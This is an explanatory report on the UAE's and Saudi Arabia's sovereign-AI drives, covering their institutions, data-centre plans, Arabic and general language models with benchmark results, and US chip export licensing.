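# The sovereign-AI ambitions of the UAE and Saudi Arabia

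## Who is behind the Gulf's AI drive, and what do they want?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are oil-exporting monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula that aim to become leading producers of artificial intelligence. Since 2017 their governments have written national AI strategies, founded research institutes and state-backed companies, trained language models and begun to build very large data centres. This aim is usually called sovereign AI, a term with two meanings that are often confused. It can mean that a state controls its AI models, data and computing power, or that they are located on its soil, and a state can have one without the other. If an American company fills a data centre in Riyadh with its own models, the machines are on Saudi soil but the kingdom controls little of what they do. An Emirati laboratory that trains a model on rented American servers controls the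 model, but the computing takes place outside the UAE.

Both versions depend on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The industry measures it in chips or in megawatts (MW) of data-centre power, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). For example, the Saudi company Humain announced a plan in October 2026 for about 27,000 chips in 84 MW, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is roughly 3 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it.

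The UAE and Saudi Arabia can pay for land, buildings and power stations, but advanced chips are scarce. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. Since 2023, exporting the best chips to the Gulf has generally required a licence from the US Commerce Department, though Washington eased the rule for the UAE in July 2026. Both countries' progress therefore depends on American policy as well as their own budgets.

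### Motives and assets

The main goal in the official documents is to secure income after oil. Saudi Arabia's AI policy is part of Vision 2030, the programme the kingdom launched in 2016 to reduce its dependence on oil. Its 2020 National Strategy for Data and AI set targets of about $20 billion in investment and 20,000 specialists by 2030. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 aims to make the country one of the world's leaders in AI by that year.

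A newer idea is to sell computing power abroad, much as the two states sell oil. Humain wants to become one of the world's leading exporters of AI, according to a shareholders' statement reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025) gives the target as 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, behind only the United States and China.

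That ranking is also a claim to influence, and both countries present themselves as a possible third pole of AI development. Security is less prominent in the published strategies, but a country that hosts American companies' servers can reasonably expect Washington to care more about its safety. Both governments also want services that work well in Arabic, since American models learned mostly from English text. The Saudis want some say over content too. Kahn reports that the designers of ALLaM, the kingdom's main language model, meant it to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics as well as to beat competitors at Arabic.

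The UAE and Saudi Arabia have capital, cheap energy, empty land and governments that can approve projects quickly. Saudi Arabia believes it can run AI software for 30% less than it would cost in the United States, Kahn writes. This is the kingdom's own estimate, and I would treat it with some caution because Nvidia's chips, the largest cost in an AI data centre, are no cheaper in Riyadh than in Texas. The saving has to come from power, land and speed of construction.

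### Abu Dhabi's network

Most of the UAE's AI effort is based in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan oversees much of it. He is a brother of the UAE's president, the country's national security adviser and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. He chairs the council that oversees the emirate's AI policy and the two companies most important to the effort, G42 and MGX. He also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds (funds that invest a state's surplus).

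G42, founded in 2018, works at every level of the AI business, from data centres to applications. Its unit Khazna builds and runs the data centres, and Core42 sells cloud computing and AI services. Its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. The US government helped to broker the Microsoft deal because of worries about G42's ties to China. G42 is also the main Emirati partner in a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, whose first large part is the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster.

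Abu Dhabi invests in AI through MGX, which Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. MGX has since bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three leading American developers. It raised $49 billion through an AI fund in July 2026 and is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. These minority stakes can bring Abu Dhabi returns and good connections, but they do not give it control of the developers' models.

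Two other institutions do the research. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the laboratory behind the Falcon models, belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founded in 2019, trains graduate students and helped G42 build the Arabic model Jais. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, chairs its trustees. The same small circle funds the research, owns the data centres and advises the state on policy. This helps explain why Abu Dhabi can commit money so quickly and why outsiders find it hard to distinguish the company from the government.

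### Saudi Arabia builds a single champion

In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman oversees the AI drive. He chairs the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government body created in 2019 that writes data and AI policy and originally developed ALLaM. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign fund of about $900 billion, and Humain, the company PIF launched in May 2025 to carry out most of the kingdom's AI plans. Wamda (2025) reported that Humain soon absorbed an older state venture, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence.

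Tareq Amin, a former executive at the state oil company Aramco, runs Humain, which sells data-centre space, cloud computing, models and applications. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists among its products a chatbot (Humain Chat), a line of computers (Horizon) and Humain One, which Kahn describes as an AI operating system. Kahn expects Humain to matter most for building data centres and leasing them to cloud providers and AI developers, and the deals it has signed since support this view.

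Humain's targets far exceed Saudi Arabia's existing data-centre capacity. In September 2026 the company was still aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*. By November the 2030 target had risen to 3 GW, twice the national target of 1.5 GW for the same year. Saudi Arabia's data centres, including those not used for AI, had a total capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. Ministry figures in IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a newswire article, show that capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 440 MW at the end of 2025, or about 93 MW a year. To reach 3 GW on time, Humain alone would have to add about 700 MW a year from 2027.

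The first big agreements came with the company's launch. NVIDIA announced up to 500 MW over five years, with several hundred thousand chips and a first batch of 18,000. Nvidia's rival AMD signed a $10 billion deal for another 500 MW. Qualcomm, another American chip designer, added a deal for 200 MW in October 2025, with the first chips due in 2026. A second round followed in Washington in November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to the White House:

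- Humain and Nvidia raised their plan to as many as 600,000 chips over three years, some of them in the United States, as Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reported.
- Elon Musk's company xAI said it would develop a 500 MW data centre with Humain, also on Nvidia chips (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) carried the announcement).
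- Amazon's cloud business, AWS, planned an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with up to 150,000 chips. Some press accounts made these all Nvidia's, but Amazon (2025) included its own Trainium chips in the total.

These figures cannot be added together, because the Nvidia chips planned for the xAI site, for example, may also count towards the 600,000. At the power per chip in Humain's October plan, 600,000 chips would need nearly 1.9 GW, four times the combined capacity of the kingdom's data centres. The US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for Humain that same month.

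### What is running and what is still a plan

Two Humain clusters are known to be operating. One uses AMD's MI355X chips, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, calls it the largest AMD cluster for inference (running trained models) outside the United States. Amin expects to deploy 13,000 AMD chips in 2026, according to Middle East AI News. The other cluster uses Nvidia chips and handles work for the Saudi Ministry of Commerce. Middle East AI News describes it as a small fraction of what Humain has committed to build. Amin had promised more by now. In August 2025, he expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025).

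Construction has started on much more. Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September. An Egyptian-Indian joint venture won a construction contract for a Riyadh data centre in October, and a contract held by Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi contractor, has grown from 50 MW to 250 MW and is worth more than $2.3 billion. Another 100 MW site in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion, was still out to tender in mid-October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain is still planning a 6 GW campus and has picked a contractor to help with the infrastructure plans.

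October's 84 MW agreement with Nvidia falls somewhere in between. Installation should begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue with Nvidia's next generation of chips in 2027, but Humain gave no contract value. AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 MW more, starting in the second half of 2027.

Electricity may delay these plans as much as chips do. Saudi Arabia generates enough of it, since IT Business Net estimates that even a 6.6 GW build-out would take only about 16% of the power the grid now delivers. But getting that power to a particular site is slow, because each site needs substations and a grid connection, and transformers take two to four years to arrive. Humain's latest borrowing came in November, when the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, agreed to lend it up to $667 million, the first loans under a January framework of up to $1.2 billion (Arab News, *Humain,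 Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog, the larger part pays for grid works that could serve 1 GW, and the smaller part buys chips for about 25 MW, less than 1% of the 2030 target.

Most of the demand that Humain can point to is foreign. Of the 84 MW in the October plan, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The cloud company Nebius also has a preliminary agreement for half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon. Foreign demand suits a would-be exporter, but it means the AI is sovereign mainly in that the data centres are on Saudi soil.

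Some of that demand also comes from companies in which Humain invests. The Californian video company Luma AI agreed to move computing work to Saudi Arabia around the time Humain led a $900 million investment in it, Semafor reported. IT Business Net reports that the xAI framework combines the 500 MW with $3 billion in equity. Amin has said that Humain's planned venture fund, of $10 billion or more, will back only companies that do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or set up a workforce in the kingdom. These customers are real users, but they are weaker evidence that Saudi compute can compete on price.

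### The search for outside money

PIF paid for most of Humain's early growth but now wants its companies to rely on it less. Amin has begun preparing a stock-market listing, which he hopes to complete in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, though Humain has announced no firm date or size. Hancock cites a Bloomberg report that the company is also seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data-centre fund. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told her that a listing would impose discipline and make borrowing cheaper, but that listing in 2029 would bring in public shareholders before Humain had done most of its spending.

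The largest sum to arrive so far comes from Aramco, which completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, leaving PIF with 51%. Aramco is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and digital assets. Since the state controls both Aramco and the National Infrastructure Fund, the kingdom is still financing Humain with its own money. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia's wider AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, $32 billion of it debt, even if only about half of the announced capacity gets built.

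### Two approaches

Abu Dhabi started earlier than Saudi Arabia and spread its effort across a company, an investment fund, a laboratory and a university. It has also invested far more in American AI developers, so it stands to profit even if its own models fall behind. Saudi Arabia has gathered data centres, models and applications into one company. It has more land to build on but tighter public finances. Alvarez & Marsal puts data-centre capacity at 12 watts per person in Saudi Arabia and around 50 in the UAE, but the UAE has only about 11 million people, so the gap in total capacity is smaller.

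They may be converging on foreign ownership. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. By September, according to Bloomberg, G42's executives had held preliminary talks about selling a majority. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that both G42 and Humain see American capital partly as a way to keep their access to American chips. If G42 sold a majority, the data centres would stay in Abu Dhabi, but the emirate would give up control of the company that runs them.

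## How good are the models they have built?

The strongest language model from either country is K2 Horizon, which Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI released in September 2026. It can compete with good open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone may download, but it trails the leading American companies' models, most clearly on hard science. The Emirati models do better in Arabic, where the newest Jais leads or matches open models of its size. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is smaller, and its public version scores below Jais.

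Developers measure a model's size in parameters, another name for its weights, and its training text in tokens. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### Falcon and the cleaned web

TII's Falcon models established Abu Dhabi's reputation in AI in 2023. At the time, most developers trained their models on a mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which they considered better training material. Curated text is limited, so TII tried to replace it with heavily cleaned web pages. Its researchers filtered out junk such as menus and spam, then removed repeated pages and passages so that the model would not train on the same text over and over.

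*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a test of small models with 1 billion (1B) and 3B parameters, trained on 27B and 60B tokens, in which only the dataset changed. The test compared three public web collections, a well-known curated collection called The Pile, and TII's own web text, which was tried raw, filtered, and both filtered and deduplicated. Each cleaning step clearly improved the scores. Models trained on the finished dataset matched OpenAI's GPT-3 series, even though the dataset left out the high-quality sources that The Pile relies on. This was a good result for the data, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, so matching it did not make these frontier models (those among the most capable in the world at the time).

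TII trained its Falcon models on a mix of 84% web text and 16% curated text, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). It trained the largest, Falcon-180B, on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. TII released Falcon-40B in May 2023 under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use, and Falcon-180B in September with limits on selling access to it.

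TII has not tried to match that size since, and has turned to small models that are cheap to run. One of them, the 7B model in *Falcon Mamba* (2024), does not use attention, the mechanism at the centre of nearly all language models. Falcon-H1 (2025), a family of models with 0.5B to 34B parameters, uses attention again as part of a hybrid design.

### How a hybrid model saves memory

Attention lets a model use all the text it has already processed. For every token, the model stores a "key", which describes what the token offers, and a "value", which holds its content. To write the next token, the model compares the current position with all the stored keys and blends the values whose keys match best. Each new token therefore adds to both the memory and the computation needed. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives dimensions for a 32B model that imply about 260 kilobytes per token at normal precision.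 At that rate, a text of 512K tokens would need 137 gigabytes, almost the entire memory of one Nvidia H200 chip.

A state-space layer keeps a running summary of fixed size instead. At each token *x*, it updates the old summary *h* and reads out a result *y*:

*h(new) = A·h(old) + B·x*, and *y = C·h(new)*

*A* sets how much of the old summary fades, *B* sets how much of the new token enters, and *C* sets what the layer reads out. In the Mamba type that TII uses, these settings depend on the token, so the layer can keep a name and drop filler. The summary takes as much memory after 500,000 tokens as after 500. But a summary of fixed size loses detail, so such a layer can struggle to copy a phone number exactly from many pages back.

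Falcon-H1 runs both mechanisms side by side:

1. Each block of the model sends the same input to a set of attention heads and a set of state-space heads.
2. The attention heads retrieve exact details, while the state-space heads carry the general thread.
3. The block joins the two outputs and passes the result on.

The state-space heads replace some of the attention heads, so the model needs a smaller attention store. If a hybrid kept a quarter of the store in the example above, the 137 gigabytes would fall to about 34, plus a small fixed amount. The store still grows with the length of the text, but much more slowly.

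The design has held up well in Arabic. *Jais 2* (2026), a report by a rival Emirati team, lists Falcon-H1-34B at 73.0% on six exam-style tests from the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 71.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B scored 74.2%, though both are about twice as large. In 2026 TII added a reasoning model (Falcon-H1R) and an Arabic version (Falcon-H1-Arabic). In October it launched three more models, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). Alsuwaidi's *Falcon-Emirati* (2026) describes one of them, which is for the Emirati dialect and culture. The same week, *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented a speech recognition model.

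### Why Arabic is hard

More than 400 million people use Arabic every day. They use Modern Standard Arabic for news and formal writing, and speak regional dialects in everyday life, which they increasingly also type in Latin letters ("Arabizi"). Writers usually leave out the short vowels, so one spelling can stand for several words. Natural Arabic text on the web is limited, and much of it is classical, religious or news prose.

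Cleaning tools designed for English make the shortage of Arabic training text worse. *Jais 3* (2026), the paper on the newest Jais models, reports that the standard filter removed 34% of a collection of fully vowelled text, mostly because classical passages run on without full stops. After the team adjusted the rules, the filter removed 0.27%.

Tokenisers are another handicap. One built mainly on English has few Arabic pieces in its vocabulary, so it breaks Arabic words into single letters, as *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (2024) explains. That project added Arabic pieces step by step, and its model produced Arabic three times as fast as its predecessor.

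The Jais 3 team found, on its own data, that an older OpenAI tokeniser, cl100k, needs 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, while the Jais 3 tokeniser needs 1.86. A model that can read 8,192 tokens at once would therefore hold fewer than 2,000 Arabic words with cl100k and about 4,400 with the Jais 3 tokeniser. Since cloud services charge by the token, Arabic users also pay more than twice as much for the same text with cl100k.

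### Jais: borrowing from English

*Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents the first Jais, a 13B-parameter model built by G42's unit Inception, MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras. The team trained it on about one part Arabic to two parts English and 0.4 parts code, so that general knowledge and reasoning learned from English would carry over to Arabic. They had 72B tokens of Arabic and used them about 1.6 times, for 116B. Another 279B tokens of English and code brought the total to 395B.

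Jais 2 has 8B and 70B versions, both trained from scratch and free to download under a licence that allows commercial use. The team relaxed its filters, built a new tokeniser with 150,272 entries and collected 624B Arabic tokens, which made up 28% of a training mix of about 2.2 trillion. The rest was about 890B tokens of general web text, 450B of mathematics, 220B of code and 45B of synthetic (machine-written) text. A smaller share of Arabic had worked better in small-scale trials, but the team raised the share to use all the Arabic it had. Its specially collected dialect text, covering 17 varieties, came to only about 600 million tokens, or 0.1% of the Arabic.

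On the leaderboard tests above, Jais 2 70B scored 79.4%, five points ahead of Llama 3.3-70B. It also led on AraGen, where another AI model grades free-form answers, with 70.7% against 62.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. Both rivals date from 2024, so these results put Jais 2 ahead of an older generation. The leaderboard tests also check which answer option a model assigns the highest probability, a method that suits reasoning models badly because they normally work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. That score probably reflects the method more than the model's Arabic.

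Jais 3, from November 2026, instead builds on finished K2 Horizon models. Its six models, from 0.9B to 375B parameters, add 201.5B tokens of further training, less than a tenth of the Jais 2 total. For the largest model, this main stage took 76,900 Nvidia H200 hours, or a little over three days on 1,000 chips. The team trained the 3.7B and 7B versions on Cerebras machines. Natural Arabic from the web and literature made up only 19% of the training data, while translated and synthetic material made up 44%. Another quarter was repeated from K2 Horizon's own training data to preserve the models' English and reasoning abilities. The average Arabic score rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model.

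According to *Jais 3*, the models lead or match the best open models in Arabic at every size, and the largest is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, though behind the strongest frontier models. The advantage is greatest among small models. The 3.7B and 7B versions beat every open model of their size on all ten tests of how well they act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. From 32B upwards, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and the closed models lead on most of these tests.

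I find Jais 3's result on AraIFBench, a test of following instructions about Arabic spelling and grammar, less convincing than some of the others. Jais 3 scores best of all on it, but its developers designed the test and used the same automatic checkers to reward the model in training. During that stage of training, the largest model's score rose from 84% to about 94%. The training data contained no test questions, but the model had practised the same kinds of task.

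The team also audited 15 sets of Arabic test questions, using models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as judges, and removed the 5.3% of questions that all three flagged as seriously flawed. One translated question asked how many letters a child writes when copying out the alphabet several times, but its official answer was based on the 26 English letters instead of the 28 Arabic ones. Cleaning up a medical test raised the largest Jais 3 model's score by nearly 14 points. Arabic scores from before and after such an audit are therefore not comparable, and small differences on the older tests mean little.

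### ALLaM: teaching Arabic to an existing model

Saudi Arabia's SDAIA built its main early models, with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters, from Meta's Llama 2. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay et al., 2024) describes the method. The developers first add Arabic word pieces to the existing vocabulary, so that Arabic takes fewer tokens. They then continue training on Arabic and English together, because a model that sees only the new language tends to lose the old one. Translated texts help connect what the model knows in the two languages. In 2024 the team reported the best results to date on three Arabic tests, with no such loss in English.

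SDAIA also trained a 7B version of ALLaM from scratch, on 4 trillion tokens of English and then 1.2 trillion of mixed text, and released a preview under Apache 2.0. It scored 67.3% on the leaderboard tests, against 72.4% for Jais 2 8B and 63.8% for Falcon-H1-7B. Humain has since taken over ALLaM and uses a 34B version in its chatbot. Comparing only the public models may therefore understate what Saudi Arabia has built, but these results don't show that ALLaM is near the frontier.

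### K2 and the general race

Abu Dhabi competes on general ability with its K2 models, which are unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2. The first, from 2024, was an English model with 65B parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to LLM360's *K2*. A 32B reasoning model followed in September 2025. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reported that it matched or beat much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and was strongest in mathematics. Its developers built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, then trained a base model of their own. According to *K2-V2* (2025), that base model outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and approached the newer Qwen3-235B.

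K2 Horizon comes from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a laboratory at MBZUAI. It has six sizes, from 0.9B parameters for watches to 375B for companies' servers. IFM trained the largest on 15 trillion tokens and four of the others on 22 trillion, using Nvidia H200 chips. About 10 trillion tokens of the training data are synthetic. IFM released the weights, training data, code and intermediate versions, mostly under Apache 2.0.

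The scores below come from IFM's download page for the model, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*. IFM took its rivals' scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis where it could and ran the other tests itself. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model with twice as many parameters as K2-Horizon.

| Test (scores in %) | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
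| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working in a computer terminal) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 76.0 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 77.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 16.9 |

K2 Horizon is close to its rivals at using tools and reading long documents, but far behind in physics. The gap to the frontier is wider than the table shows, because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer stronger models than the two listed. IFM's comparison also leaves out Qwen3.8, which did better than the larger Jais 3 models on most agent tests. The result is still impressive for a university laboratory founded only in May 2025, and few institutions outside the United States and China have come as close to the frontier.

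### How sovereign are the models?

All of these families depend on foreign components, to varying degrees. The chips come from Nvidia and Cerebras, both American. TII trained Falcon-180B in Amazon's cloud, and the Jais 2 team used Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, supercomputers that Cerebras and G42 built in California. Even K2 Horizon's training runs sent copies of the model to Amazon's storage service.

Foreign models also produced some of the training data. The Jais 3 team used China's GLM-5 to translate conversations into Arabic dialects and Alibaba's Qwen to rewrite web pages. When the team checked the K2 Horizon data it planned to reuse, it found 27,120 records, about 0.2% of the 13.7 million, in which the assistant identified itself as another model, usually ChatGPT. This suggests that foreign models, or models trained on their output, produced some of that data.

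The developers have responded by taking control of the whole development process. When K2 Think V2 replaced the Chinese base model with K2-V2, its makers called it "fully sovereign" because every stage from data selection to evaluation was now open, according to Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*. Eric Xing, IFM's founder, argues in a 2026 MBZUAI statement that progress requires being able to examine and improve the technology, not just rent access to it. He also told Reuters that openness and competitive performance can go together, The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reported.

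Openness reduces dependence on foreign software suppliers. Nobody can take back weights a government has downloaded, so even a model built on Llama or Qwen will keep working if Meta or Alibaba stops cooperating. With its own data and code, Abu Dhabi can also change a model in ways that an American supplier might refuse. But openness does little about hardware, because each new generation of models still needs American chips.

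## How did they get American chips, and what may they do with them?

Both countries buy their chips with the US government's permission. Between 2023 and 2026 the UAE moved from case-by-case licences to a list of approved buyers that need no licence. In return it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. Saudi Arabia still depends on individual licences. Buyers in both countries may train models on the chips or rent them out, but US law restricts who else may receive the hardware. Since November 2026 it has also restricted how much computing power they can rent to Chinese companies.

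### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, handles the licences. For an AI chip, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The exporter, which may be Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud company, finds the chip's category. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090.a.
2. The exporter checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, including A:5 for close partners, D:4 for missile-technology concerns and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.
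3. If the chip needs a licence, the exporter applies, naming the buyer, the users and the purpose. BIS reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments.
4. An approval sets a maximum quantity and usually adds conditions, for example on security and reporting.

The controls still apply after delivery, so a Gulf company that wants to transfer a server to its neighbour may need another licence. They also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology to make them.

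### The first licences and the Microsoft deal

Nvidia disclosed in August 2023 that the US government had begun to require licences for its best chips for some Middle Eastern customers. That October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to most countries in the D:1, D:4 and D:5 groups. This covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which were both in D:4, a list drawn up over concerns about missiles. Companies with a Chinese parent also needed a licence wherever they were located, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Dubai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this rule to 17 November 2023.

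G42 had used Chinese equipment and invested in Chinese companies, which made it harder for the company to get American chips. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in April 2024 helped solve this problem. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies worked with the American and Emirati governments on a binding agreement, which they signed, covering security and permitted uses. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment, according to press reports at the time. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes Microsoft as G42's biggest customer as well as an investor.

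The licences that followed went to Microsoft, for its own data centres in the UAE. Under the Biden administration it accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400, in the form of newer GB300 chips. The number of physical chips is much smaller, because one GB300 has the computing power of many A100s. Microsoft has since committed $15.2 billion to the UAE, including a 200 MW expansion through G42's Khazna, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026).

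### Caps that never took effect

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide limits on sales of American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, let 18 close partners buy freely and barred sales to China and other embargoed countries. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, got a quota.

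BIS measured the quota in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The basic cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count toward the cap, and American cloud companies could apply for a separate and more generous allowance.

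The basic cap was low for Abu Dhabi's plans. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000 at its fastest, so the cap would have allowed only about 13,000 of them.

Exporters were generally due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, the day President Trump arrived in Riyadh, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned one. Each government's access came to depend on what it could negotiate.

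### The 2025 bargain

The UAE reached its agreement two days later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and operate with American companies. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, the transfer of chips to buyers or countries without approval. The two governments would also tighten checks on customers. They reserved the computing power for approved cloud providers and American "hyperscalers", which run the largest cloud data centres.

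The UAE's side of the deal included cutting AI ties with China and investing in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Press reports in 2025 put the proposed supply at up to 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and most of the rest for American companies.

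Stargate UAE, the 1 GW first stage, followed a week later. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. If that is right, an American company will decide how most of these Emirati-owned chips are used.

Exporters still had to apply for licences despite the framework. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each company's allowance was well over twice what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed its entire country.

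### How much data centre do 35,000 chips fill?

Humain's October plan calls for about 27,000 chips using up to 84 MW, or about 3.1 kilowatts (kW) per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 109 MW.

Nvidia's own equipment draws less power per chip than Humain's figure. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips and uses roughly 130 to 140 kW, or 1.8 to 1.9 kW a chip. Humain's figure probably includes cooling, storage, networking and some spare capacity. It is also a maximum, and part of the installation will use Nvidia's next-generation chips, which need more power.

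Epoch AI's estimates for Stargate UAE are closer to the rack figure. It expects 200 MW of computing equipment, not counting cooling, to match about 253,000 H100s. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so that would be about 100,000 GB300s at 2 kW each. The two ratios give a plausible range:

| | At 3.1 kW a chip (Humain's plan) | At 2 kW a chip (computing equipment only) |
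|---|---|---|
| Power for 35,000 chips | 109 MW | 70 MW |
| Chips in 200 MW | about 64,000 | about 100,000 |
| Chips in 1 GW | about 320,000 | about 500,000 |

G42's allowance from the November 2025 approvals would therefore fill between a third and just over half of Stargate's first 200 MW. Humain's allowance would cover its October plan, assuming Humain had not already used much of the allowance. But it is only about 6% of the 600,000 chips in Humain's agreement with Nvidia.

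### Is Stargate UAE running?

There was no good evidence by early December 2026 that Stargate's first 200 MW had started up. Reuters reported in September that this capacity was due in 2026. On 23 November, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with 0 MW in operation, and projected 200 MW for December.

That projection is fairly uncertain, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from November 2025. It shows two partly built halls and no clear sign of others. Epoch AI judged their progress by comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late. Its median estimate for the full 1 GW is January 2028. The remaining 4 GW will probably be spread across several sites around the country instead of one campus. Reuters' sources attributed this change to Iran's attacks on the UAE in 2026.

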